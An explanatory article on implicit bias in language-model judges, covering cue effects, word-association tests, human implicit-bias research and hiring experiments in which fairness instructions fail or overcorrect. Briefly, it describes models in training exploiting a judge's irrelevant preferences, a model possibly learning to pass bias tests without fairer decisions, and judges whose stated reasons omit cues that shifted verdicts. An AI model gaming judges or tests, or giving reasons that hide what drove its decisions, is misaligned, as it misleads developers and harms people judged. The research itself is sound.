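# Why instructing models to be fair may not remove implicit evaluative bias

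## What is implicit evaluative bias in a model judge?

A model judge is a language model used to score, rank, accept or reject things such as essays, chatbot answers or job applications. Implicit evaluative bias is a systematic shift in the judge's verdicts caused by a feature that is irrelevant under the stated criteria. The judge disavows the bias when asked about it and does not mention it in its written reasons.

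A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. Depending on the prompt, the same program can act as a translator or a judge. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a typical judging prompt. It describes the task, defines each score from 1 to 5, supplies a question and an answer, and asks for written feedback followed by a whole number. Other prompts show two answers and ask for the better one. Developers train some judges to turn a question and an answer directly into a number, without writing any text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call these judges discriminative and those that write out a judgment generative.

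Developers use model judges to compare models on benchmarks, so a judge that favors long answers raises the wordiest model's ranking. They also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that the judge scores highly. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model in training can learn habits that exploit the judge's irrelevant preferences instead of getting better at the task.

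Models also judge people. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) lists job screening, lending and legal risk assessment among current uses, and notes that a handful of models make an enormous number of decisions. It also describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. The paper argues for a loop in which biased decisions produce biased outcomes, which end up in the next model's training data. The experiments demonstrated the copying, but the rest of the loop is plausible and not measured in the paper, which is a commentary.

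### The cue effect

A cue is a feature of the input that the stated criteria make irrelevant. To find out whether a cue matters, one changes it and nothing else. Call the original input x, and let T be a change that touches only the cue, so that x and T(x) form a counterfactual pair. Let s be the judge's score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define an unbiased judge as one for which

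E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for the expected, or average, score. The average is there because a model can give different scores to the same prompt on different runs. The cue effect is the difference between the two sides, E[s(T(x))] − E[s(x)].

Suppose a judge gives an unsigned answer an average score of 7.0 out of 10. Someone then adds a line crediting the answer to an outdated model, without changing the answer itself, and the average drops to 6.2. The cue effect is 6.2 − 7.0 = −0.8. Xu and colleagues built similar pairs by putting an unflattering label, "GPT-2:", or a flattering one, "GPT-4:", in front of an answer.

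This subtraction doesn't require knowing what score the answer deserved. That separates bias from plain error, a distinction Zhou and colleagues insist on. A judge that prefers an answer giving 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged quality, even if no cue influenced it. A judge could also have a large cue effect and still give the right score in one of the two conditions.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a test detects bias. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how much models agree with the same statements when those statements are attributed to no one, to "a person" or to a large language model (LLM). In the study, OpenAI's o3-mini agreed more with statements attributed to an author than with those that had none, by 0.67% for a person and 0.60% for an LLM. A test that compared only the person and LLM labels would have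 found almost no difference. Mistral's model, by contrast, agreed most when the statement had no author.

When a judge chooses between two answers, the cue effect is the change in how often it picks one of them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On one set of questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. To count as bias, the shift also has to be systematic. If a label flips ten decisions in favour of an applicant and ten against, the judge is unstable, but the label doesn't help or hurt applicants overall.

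### When a feature counts as a cue

Social cues suggest who somebody is, such as a name, a dialect, or a stated religion. Evaluation cues come from the judging task, such as an answer's position, its length, whether it has citations, and whether it resembles the judge's own style. An author label is a social cue if it names a social group and an evaluation cue if it names a model. Instructions can also contain cues. Li and colleagues found that judges changed some of their scores when the rubric ran from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5.

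Whether these features are relevant depends on the task. Length matters if the question set a word limit, and fluency in Spanish matters for a hospital interpreter but hardly for a warehouse worker. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) therefore uses "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift, and leaves it to a later audit to decide whether the factor was inappropriate for the task.

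Some features are hard to classify because the criteria seem to exclude them but they carry real information. In *The Silent Judge*, for example, the prompt told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, and some answers were labelled as coming from a human expert. A judge that cannot check every fact might reasonably treat expertise as weak evidence of correctness, and might distrust an explanation of a scientific question dated 1950. This justification is much weaker for short stories, where GPT-4o still shifted by 16 points towards the newer label. Whoever writes the criteria can best resolve the ambiguity by saying whether the judge should assess the text alone. If it should, the label is a cue, even if it would be informative in other settings.

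### What "implicit" means for a model

The most influential evidence comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 existing bias tests, and it did very well. On questions that lacked the information to single anyone out, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. They then wrote two tests that never ask for an opinion about a group.

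Their word-association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from their reaction times. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the prompt supplies two names, say Julia and Ben, with a shuffled list of words, half of them to do with weddings and half with offices. The model must write one of the names after each word. The score is

(share of Julia's words that are wedding words) + (share of Ben's words that are office words) − 1

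If Julia gets all seven wedding words and Ben all seven office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If each gets five of the stereotypical words and two of the others, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Zero means no association, and a negative score means an association opposite to the stereotype.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four models built on Meta's Llama. They used 33,600 distinct prompts to test 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19. In one response they reproduce, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The larger models tended to show more bias.

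The other test measures bias in decisions by having the model write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them, such as leading a workshop on weddings and leading one on management. A score of 0.5 is unbiased, meaning the disadvantaged group gets the worse role half the time. Bias again appeared on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though it was weaker and more variable than in the word test. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people, but it still tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also mostly missed the bias when asked to check its own responses. The bias shrank when the model answered yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, which is some reason to expect judges comparing two candidates to show more bias than judges scoring one.

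Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's word associations predict its decisions by giving it both tasks in a single prompt. A one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68 (a regression coefficient of 0.986), which would turn a 50% chance into roughly 73%. Some of this link may reflect GPT-4 staying consistent with what it had just written, because its word assignments were still in its context when it decided and the decision task deliberately mirrors the word task, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

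Other researchers have since tested newer models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, found the same gap between direct and indirect tests in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reran the word test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before. They ran it with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers.

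| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude row isolates the effect of reasoning better because it compares the same model with reasoning off and on. Reasoning produced no such drop for words like "cause", which people rate as neutral but which tend to appear with negative words in ordinary text ("cause damage"). Apsel and Jones think reasoning may bring in the values that developers stressed in training. They also say that a lower score could be specific to this task and that the bias could still appear in others.

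The same test gives some models high scores on dialect. Bui and colleagues applied it to German dialects in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues applied it to Straattaal, a Dutch street variety with many words from migrant languages. When run with little or no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for linking Straattaal words to names typical of people with a migration background, while Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Such a link partly reflects knowledge of who speaks the variety, and a strong association does not by itself show that a model gives anyone a lower mark.

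However, *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which signals social groups through their characteristics instead of naming them, found nearly identical explicit and implicit bias scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. With these cues, the models were worse at declining to answer when information was missing (Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.76), but their guesses did not lean much towards the stereotype. The gap that Bai and colleagues found therefore exists in many models, but its size depends on the model, the reasoning setting and the test.

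The word "implicit" is open to dispute. Oldenhof and colleagues gave the model version of the word test to 40 Dutch speakers. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 completed tests they assigned every word to the stereotypical name, which looks like deliberate sorting. The researchers conclude that the test is indirect because it does not ask for the attitude outright, but that this does not prove an automatic process is involved. Bai and colleagues likewise say that their method implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states.

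Whether a judge's bias is "implicit" should be decided from observable evidence, including the judge's stated reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached labels for source, date, age, gender, ethnicity and education to answers. The six judges they tested mostly mentioned the labels at or near 0% of the time, even where the labels shifted their verdicts. One exception was Qwen3-235B, which cited the date in 57% of its reasons on factual questions. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as unverbalized if it shifts decisions significantly and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. A bias that favours a minority also counts. In their loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often on identical finances, and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

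Few of these studies also asked the judge directly whether it prefers, for example, recent answers. For many evaluation cues, it is well documented that judges don't mention the cue, but only assumed that they would deny favoring it.

### The path from cue to verdict

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. A cue in the input, such as a label, changes the activations, which then hold some internal representation of the cue. Later layers may or may not use that representation to produce the verdict. Somebody may then combine several verdicts into one result. A remedy can act at several points in this process.

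| Where the remedy acts | Example | What becomes of the author label |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Blinding: delete the label before judging | It never reaches the model |
| Prompt | Ask the judge to be fair, or name the bias to avoid | The model still processes it, next to the request |
| Weights | Fine-tuning: train the judge further on examples where labels do not predict quality | The model processes it with different weights |
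| Activations | Activation editing: alter the activations while the model runs | The edit changes the part that varies with the label |
| Aggregation | A panel: average several judges | Each judge may still react, and the reactions may cancel |

Not everyone can use every row of the table. Someone who uses a closed model through a company's website can usually change little besides the prompt, the input and the aggregation. Xu and colleagues measured the behaviour of seven judges but analysed activations in only three, all open models.

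If one of these remedies brings the score of the answer with the unflattering label from 6.2 back to 7.0, the score alone doesn't show whether the bias was removed or suppressed. Removal means the label can no longer affect the verdict. Under suppression, the model still represents the label, and a differently worded prompt might bring back the 0.8-point drop.

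## What happens when people's implicit associations are changed?

Psychologists encountered the difference between hiding a bias and removing it long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Many people sincerely believe in equal treatment and still favour some applicants over others with the same record. One popular explanation is that learned associations, such as a link between a racial group and danger, come to mind automatically and influence the decision. If so, weakening the associations should make decisions fairer. Researchers have tested this idea in hundreds of experiments. They can change people's scores on tests of association, but they have rarely changed behaviour.

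### The Implicit Association Test and the theory behind it

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Bai and colleagues adapted for language models, is a timed sorting task. Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, used a version about race. Faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys. In one part of the test, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share the other key with bad words. In another part the faces swap keys, so that Black faces go with good words. Leaving out some corrections for errors and very slow answers, the score is

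D = (average time when Black shares a key with good − average time when White shares a key with good) / standard deviation of the person's response times

The standard deviation measures how much the times vary. Someone who averages 900 milliseconds in one part and 700 in the other, with a standard deviation of 400, scores (900 − 700)/400 = 0.5. Researchers read a positive score as an implicit preference for White people and zero as no preference. The test is an implicit measure because researchers don't ask participants what they think of either group.

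*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) explains why so many researchers wanted to lower scores on these measures. In dual-process theories, automatic mental processes are fast and unintended, while deliberate ones are slow and controlled. Deliberate thinking guides behaviour when people want to be fair, know that they might not be, and have time to reflect. Otherwise automatic associations have more influence, as when a manager skims the fortieth application of the day. These theories therefore suggest that changing people's automatic associations would reduce unintended discrimination.

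Implicit measures predict behaviour weakly. Five earlier meta-analyses that Forscher and colleagues list put the correlation between 0.10 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect prediction. But a correlation doesn't show that implicit associations cause behaviour. Growing up in a society that associates a group with crime could produce both a high IAT score and biased decisions, even if the implicit association did not cause the decisions.

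### What 492 studies found

To study cause and effect, Forscher and colleagues collected 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. In each experiment, different groups went through different procedures and then took an implicit test, usually the IAT. Nearly two thirds of the experiments concerned relations between social groups, and the rest covered topics such as drinking and phobias.

An ordinary meta-analysis averages studies that compared the same two conditions, but these studies compared many different ones. Network meta-analysis handles this by combining direct comparisons with indirect ones. Suppose that, relative to a neutral task, looking at pictures of admired Black people lowers scores by 0.3 and a mood exercise lowers them by 0.1. We can then infer that the pictures lower scores by 0.2 more than the mood exercise, even if no experiment compared the two. The method assumes that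 each procedure works much the same way whatever it is compared with, and a statistical check showed no significant violation of that assumption.

The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, which measure the typical spread between people's scores. A value of −0.29 means that the average score was 0.29 standard deviations lower than after a neutral task.

| Procedure | Example | Change in implicit bias |
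|---|---|---|
| Goals to weaken bias | Asking people to show no bias on the test | −0.29 |
| Weakening associations directly | Showing admired Black people and despised White people | −0.23 |
| Weakening associations indirectly | Taking the perspective of a Black person | −0.23 |
| Affirmation | Thinking about a value important to one's group | −0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Threat | Having to give a speech before judges | +0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |
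| Mental depletion | Holding a long number in mind | +0.24 |

These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology. The true effects may be even smaller, because the more precise studies tended to find weaker effects, as one would expect if small studies with null results often went unpublished.

Giving people a goal of weakening their bias changed scores the most, and this category is the closest to a fairness instruction. It includes requests to respond without bias, reminders of social norms against prejudice, if-then plans for responding, and instructions to fake a good score. Its effects grew over the years, and Forscher and colleagues suggest this may be because later studies showed that people can control their answers, particularly when the instructions are specific enough.

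The results for behaviour were much weaker. Only 94 of the 571 samples of participants included a behavioural task, and Forscher and colleagues defined behaviour broadly, to include how close people sat to a Black stranger and how they intended to vote. Directly weakening associations reduced biased behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.20. None of the other procedures meant to reduce bias had a statistically significant effect on behaviour, including the goals that had changed test scores the most. The largest behavioural effect, an increase in bias of 0.39 standard deviations, came from six procedures that threatened people's sense of themselves but had hardly changed implicit scores.

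Forscher and colleagues then tested for mediation, meaning that a procedure changes behaviour by way of the implicit measure. The size of such an indirect effect is a product:

(effect of the procedure on the implicit measure) × (relation between the implicit measure and behaviour when the procedure is held constant)

If either factor is zero, the indirect effect through the implicit measure is also zero. Sixty-three samples had the data for this calculation. No type of procedure had an indirect effect distinguishable from zero, and results varied so little across studies that a subgroup with strong mediation is unlikely. A similar analysis of 187 samples found no mediation for self-reported attitudes either.

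Even if implicit associations do cause biased behaviour, procedures of this strength would barely change it. The correlation between implicit measures and behaviour in these experiments was only 0.09. If the association caused all of that correlation, lowering the implicit score by 0.29 would reduce biased behaviour by about 0.29 × 0.09 = 0.026 standard deviations. If half the variation in implicit scores were random noise, the reduction would double to about 0.05, which is still tiny.

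### Why the mediation might be missing

The most radical explanation is that automatic associations don't cause behaviour. Forscher and colleagues compare them to a scar, left by concepts that often occur together in a person's surroundings. The surroundings would then produce both the association and the biased behaviour, which would explain why the two correlate and why changing one doesn't change the other. But this account on its own doesn't predict some older findings. For instance, implicit measures and behaviour agree less closely in people with more working memory. Dual-process theories do predict this, because such people can control their automatic responses better.

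Another possibility is that the measures are too noisy. IAT scores also depend on how well someone switches between tasks or holds back a first impulse, which could hide a real link with behaviour. But noise in the IAT can't explain why behaviour changed so little, because comparing the behaviour of two groups doesn't involve their IAT scores. Noise in the behavioural tasks might explain it, since many studies recorded a single act, such as one choice of seat, which is a poor measure of how someone generally behaves.

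Some behavioural tasks may also have been poorly suited to detecting an effect. A maths test gives people time to think, so a theory of automatic influence might not predict any change in their scores. Forscher and colleagues tested whether the gap between implicit and behavioural effects depended on how deliberate or impulsive the behaviour was, and found no sign that it did. They advise caution about this result because most studies reported too little detail to classify the tasks with confidence.

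The experiments were also short, with only 3% of the samples given a procedure that took more than one session, and 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students. A few minutes of looking at pictures may be too little to change an association that took decades to form, even if changing it would alter behaviour. Some procedures probably changed scores without changing associations. For example, when people follow instructions to fake the test, their behaviour afterwards doesn't show how associations affect behaviour.

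To separate these explanations, researchers would need a procedure that produces large, clear changes in associations in several domains, followed by reliable measures of behaviour. If behaviour still didn't change, that would strongly support the scar account. If it changed along with the associations, the earlier procedures were probably too weak. Forscher and colleagues suggest starting with politics, where implicit and explicit attitudes agree more closely. They cite an experiment in which Smith, Ratliff and Nosek told people that a new policy proposal came from either Democrats or Republicans. The change in implicit attitudes accounted for the party label's whole effect on stated attitudes, both immediately and five days later. However, those attitudes were newly formed, and the outcome was an opinion rather than behaviour.

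The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether associations can cause biased behaviour. There is much stronger evidence that existing ways of changing associations don't reliably change how people act.

### Scores that bounce back

In 2014, Lai and colleagues ran a contest to find the best way to lower IAT scores. Research teams submitted 17 interventions, which the organisers tested on 17,021 people. Eight lowered scores when participants took the IAT straight afterwards. The most effective was a vivid story in which a White man attacks the reader and a Black man rescues them. Asking people to consider egalitarian values mostly failed.

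Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in a sequel also called *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, retested the successful interventions to see whether the effects lasted. They also gave more detail on the five appeals to values. Only one had worked, a text praising multiculturalism, and its readers had also been told to think "Black = Good" during the test. That instruction may have caused the effect.

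The sequel had 6,321 participants in two studies. All the interventions lowered scores immediately, and none had a detectable effect after a delay of several hours to several days. In the smaller study, participants given the rescue story at first scored 0.67 standard deviations below a control group that got no intervention. When they came back, about three days later on average, they scored slightly higher than the control group.

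Lai and colleagues also included a sham intervention for comparison. It told participants to slow down when Black faces shared a key with bad words and to speed up when White faces did. This presumably left their associations unchanged, but in the smaller study it moved scores more than any real intervention did, so by scores alone it would have seemed the best way to reduce racial bias. The average score was 0.05, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.54 in the control group.

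Habit-breaking training aims for longer-lasting change by treating bias as a bad habit that people can overcome if they notice it, care about it and practise specific strategies against it. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* (Cox, 2022) reviews the evidence from the perspective of one of the training's developers. In the first trial, with 91 students, IAT scores stayed lower for eight weeks. Two larger trials replicated the gains in awareness of bias and concern about it. Patricia Devine, whose work on prejudice as a habit underlies the training, also co-wrote the 2019 meta-analysis, so its disappointing results did not come from opponents of the approach.

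Greater awareness and concern may not be enough to change what people do. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large professional services firm, where some employees watched an hour-long video about bias and how to control it. They expressed more support for women and stronger intentions to promote inclusion than colleagues who watched a video on another subject. But when they later had the chance to mentor new employees or nominate someone for recognition, they were no more likely to act in support of women.

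Most evaluations of implicit bias training don't measure behaviour. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy et al., 2024) reviewed 77 studies. Five measured whether health workers behaved differently, and none measured how patients fared. Seven used random assignment, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour.

### Instructions to be fair

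The research on associations leaves out a simpler approach, which is to control an association's influence on the decision without changing the association. Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, reviewed 38 studies that measured decisions about people, such as hiring, grading and verdicts. Interventions that targeted automatic associations clearly reduced bias in the decisions in one of four studies. Interventions aimed at the individual decision-maker, including those four, had strong effects in seven of 18 studies, while changes to the decision procedure, such as fixing the criteria in advance, had strong effects in 14 of 18.

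These are counts of studies, so a small online simulation weighs as much as a large field trial. The review also puts a study in its lowest category if the control group showed no bias, although such a study provides little evidence about whether the intervention works.

The review reports mixed results for instructions. In two jury studies, instructions and videos about implicit bias made jurors discuss bias more, but did not reliably reduce disparities in verdicts and sometimes led jurors to overcorrect. In a hiring study, by contrast, an on-screen reminder that age can bias evaluations narrowed or closed the gap in ratings between older and younger applicants. The reminder gave raters something specific to do by naming one bias and directing their attention to job-relevant skills.

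In two older experiments, reported in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two kinds of instruction. They studied how people interpret new evidence on social issues as support for what they already believe, and how people look for evidence that confirms their first impression of someone's personality. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves how they would have rated a study if its results had pointed the other way. In both experiments, telling participants to consider the opposite corrected their judgments more than asking them to be fair did.

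A plausible reason for this result is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to change when asked to be fair. A wish to please the experimenters is a less likely reason. As Lord and colleagues note, the fairness instruction put more pressure on people to give the desired response, so it should have worked better if they were trying to please. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced the bias, even without an explicit instruction to consider it. However, these experiments dealt with prior beliefs and first impressions, and the result may not hold for race or gender.

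Practice with feedback can also help when a reminder isn't enough. Finnegan, Garnham and Oakhill (2023), in *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*, used a task in which people quickly decide whether two words, such as "electrician" and "mother", could refer to the same person. In earlier research with this task, people made fewer mistakes after being reminded that jobs no longer belong to one sex, but they still made some. Finnegan and colleagues instead told people after each answer whether it was correct. Performance improved, including on new word pairs, and the improvement remained a week later. The study measured only performance on this task, so it doesn't show whether the participants would treat a female electrician any differently.

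### What carries over to models

The 2019 meta-analysis gives a reason for caution when testing model judges, because a lower score on an implicit measure doesn't show that decisions have changed. Suppose a fairness instruction cuts a judge's score on Bai and colleagues' word-association test from 0.6 to 0.1. The judge might still give the same essay a lower mark under one name than under another. Comparing its marks on counterfactual pairs would show whether it does. The meta-analysis can't show that telling a model judge to be fair will fail, since most of its procedures targeted associations, and even the goals category mixed requests to be unbiased with tips for beating the test.

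The same caution applies to the lower word-test scores that Apsel and Jones found when models reasoned before answering. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word scores predicted its decisions, but in people a correlation of this kind did not mean that changing the score would change the behaviour. In a possible parallel to the sham intervention, a model whose training data included bias tests could learn to produce balanced word lists without marking essays any differently.

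Models differ from people in several ways that make them easier to study. Taking a test can affect a person's later scores. In the control group of the smaller 2016 study, the average IAT score fell from 0.60 at the first test to 0.44 at the last, probably because participants had got used to the task. A researcher can run a model on the same essay with and without a cue, starting from the same state each time, and repeat this until the random variation averages out. Noisy measurement is therefore a much less plausible explanation for finding no effect in a model than in people.

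Forscher and colleagues wanted an experiment that changes the association itself and then measures behaviour. Researchers can come closer to this with models, because they can also edit a model's internals. They still have to find the activations that carry the association and make sure the edit doesn't disturb anything else.

We can infer little about models from the way these effects fade in people. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can affect the model only while it is in the prompt. Its effect can't wear off over a weekend as the rescue story's did, though it may work for one cue or task and fail for another. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and those changes last until someone trains the model again. People, by contrast, return to surroundings that may reteach them the old associations.

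The 1984 experiments suggest trying an instruction that tells model judges to consider what score the answer would get under a different name. Only tests on models can show whether this works better than a plain request for fairness. A judge's written guess about that other score might be wrong, but one can change the name and run the judge again. People can only imagine the opposite case, because they cannot read the same essay for the first time twice.

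## Does telling a model judge to be fair change its verdicts?

Telling a model judge to be fair changes its verdicts but doesn't always improve them. In some experiments, an instruction nearly eliminated a bias. In others, the bias persisted or grew, or it disappeared only because the judge began to reject every applicant.

Researchers have tried several kinds of instruction. A fairness instruction is a general request to be fair or not to discriminate. A bias-aware prompt names and describes a particular bias to avoid. In self-critique, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for bias and may then revise it.

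### Hiring tests, simple and realistic

The first results were encouraging. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues gave language models short scenarios, such as hiring or credit decisions, and changed only the person's race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that the gaps between groups nearly vanished when the prompt stressed how important it was that demographic characteristics "do not influence this decision". Veldanda and colleagues had similar success in 2023 with real résumés and swapped names.

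Karvonen and Marks tested whether this would hold up in more realistic hiring conditions. They showed models more than a hundred real IT résumés, each under names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version of the test, the racial gap in interview rates averaged at most about 2 percentage points for each model. They then added the company's name (Meta), the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, all details that a recruiter's prompt might well contain.

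The table gives the results with those details. Each number is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination is illegal | 14.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Discriminate in neither direction, or we face legal trouble | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
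| Double-check for hidden assumptions | 14.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Long statement of equal-opportunity principles | 13.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

Averaged over the four instructions, Mistral's gap in favour of Black candidates was almost 12 points. The models also tended to favour women, usually by less. No wording was best for every model. The instruction to discriminate in neither direction worked far better than the others with Mistral, but with Gemini it left a larger gap than the bare legal reminder. The models still favoured Black candidates even though that instruction explicitly rules out favouring historically disadvantaged groups and the long statement warns that a hiring system might favour one group "even with good intentions".

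Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after deleting all phrases about wanting many different voices, like those on Meta's page, from the culture text, so these phrases do not seem to explain the bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) also found bias in this direction. It tested 14 models, and those from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points.

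Every prompt in the experiment included an anti-bias instruction, so the results show that large gaps can persist despite such instructions, but not how large the gaps would have been without them. The instructions may have narrowed the gaps, had no effect, or even caused part of them.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. With the Meta details still in the prompt, the average gaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were then between 0 and 4 points. But the gaps returned, at about 5 to 8 points, when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. When told to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o interviewed 6.3% of the candidates with White names and 12.6% of those with Black names, although the résumés were the same.

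Differences in acceptance rates may explain some of this pattern. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test and 40% with the Meta details. Gemma-2 27B, one of Google's open models, only went from 95% to 80%, and its racial gap rose only from about 0.4 points to about 2. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are borderline, so a small bias based on names changes fewer decisions than it would if the model were more selective. The simple tests may therefore have hidden a bias that the models already had. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4o accepted only about 75% of candidates in the simple test and its racial gap was still only about 1 point.

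### Gaps that close because everyone gets the same answer

Acceptance rates matter even more in Nguyen and Tan's (2025) *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, which tested two very small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models read invented profiles of university or job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White, and answered yes or no.

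To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan took each set of qualifications and compared the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The BiasScore is

100 × (average, over all profiles, of the standard deviation of the four decisions)

A profile contributes 0 if the model treats all four versions alike. If the model accepts two and rejects two, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the profile contributes 50, the maximum. If it accepts only one, the profile contributes about 43.

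These are the results for university admissions. The acceptance columns show the change in percentage points from the model's rate with no instruction.

| Instruction | Gemma BiasScore | Gemma acceptance | Llama BiasScore | Llama acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | | 14.20 | |
| Do not discriminate by race, gender or religion | 19.60 | −25.2 | 0.87 | +47.1 |
| The same, "as it is illegal and unethical" | 23.07 | −13.4 | 0.05 | +47.6 |
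| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 | −55.4 | 16.52 | +27.9 |
| It is very important that race and other traits do not influence this | 5.49 | −51.6 | 0.00 | +47.7 |

The plain request not to discriminate made Gemma more biased. The instruction rejecting affirmative action brought its score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. Llama instead accepted nearly everyone under most of the instructions. Results were similar for job applications, where the plain request raised Gemma's BiasScore from 8.55 to 20.34, and every instruction that brought it to zero did so by making Gemma reject all the applicants.

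Gemma's score of 5.49 is not evidence of a real improvement, because the model accepted so few applicants. Its acceptance rate was originally about 55% and fell by 51.6 points, to less than 4%. At that rate, the highest possible BiasScore is about 6.5, which Gemma would reach if every applicant it accepted were the only one accepted out of four with the same qualifications. Its score is close to that maximum, so when Gemma did accept someone, it usually rejected most of the equally qualified applicants with other names.

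Models with 2 or 3 billion weights are much smaller than most people would choose as judges, and they may react to any stern sentence by changing all their answers. So these results are weak evidence of how a stronger model would respond to the same words. But they show that a bias score can reach zero while the judge becomes useless. This paper and the one by Karvonen and Marks both go on to edit the models' activations, with better results.

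### Instructions that push in one direction

An instruction can also move verdicts towards one group, regardless of which group the judge favoured before. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had models act as hiring managers for 120 résumés. In some runs they added the line "You must uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" and asked for fair and unbiased evaluation. Without that line, the models tended to hire women more often than men with identical résumés but to offer the women less money.

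The added line did not reliably reduce the hiring gap or the pay gap, and with GPT-3.5 it seems to have created a hiring gap. When pronouns signalled gender, that model's hiring decisions originally showed no detectable difference between genders (p = 0.26, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time). With the added line, p fell to about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The line and the request for reasons did best on pay, where the bias had favoured men. This would make sense if the line simply pushed decisions towards women, which would narrow the pay gap and widen the hiring gap. The line could plausibly do that because it mentions diversity and inclusion as well as fairness, but the study doesn't test this explanation directly.

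This study deserves limited weight because its models are old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, an early Mistral model and Gemini 1.0) and its bias measure uses p-values, which depend on the number of trials as well as the size of the gap. Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably reduce bias either, and it made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models, also found that asking for reasons didn't reliably reduce hiring bias and sometimes seemed to increase it.

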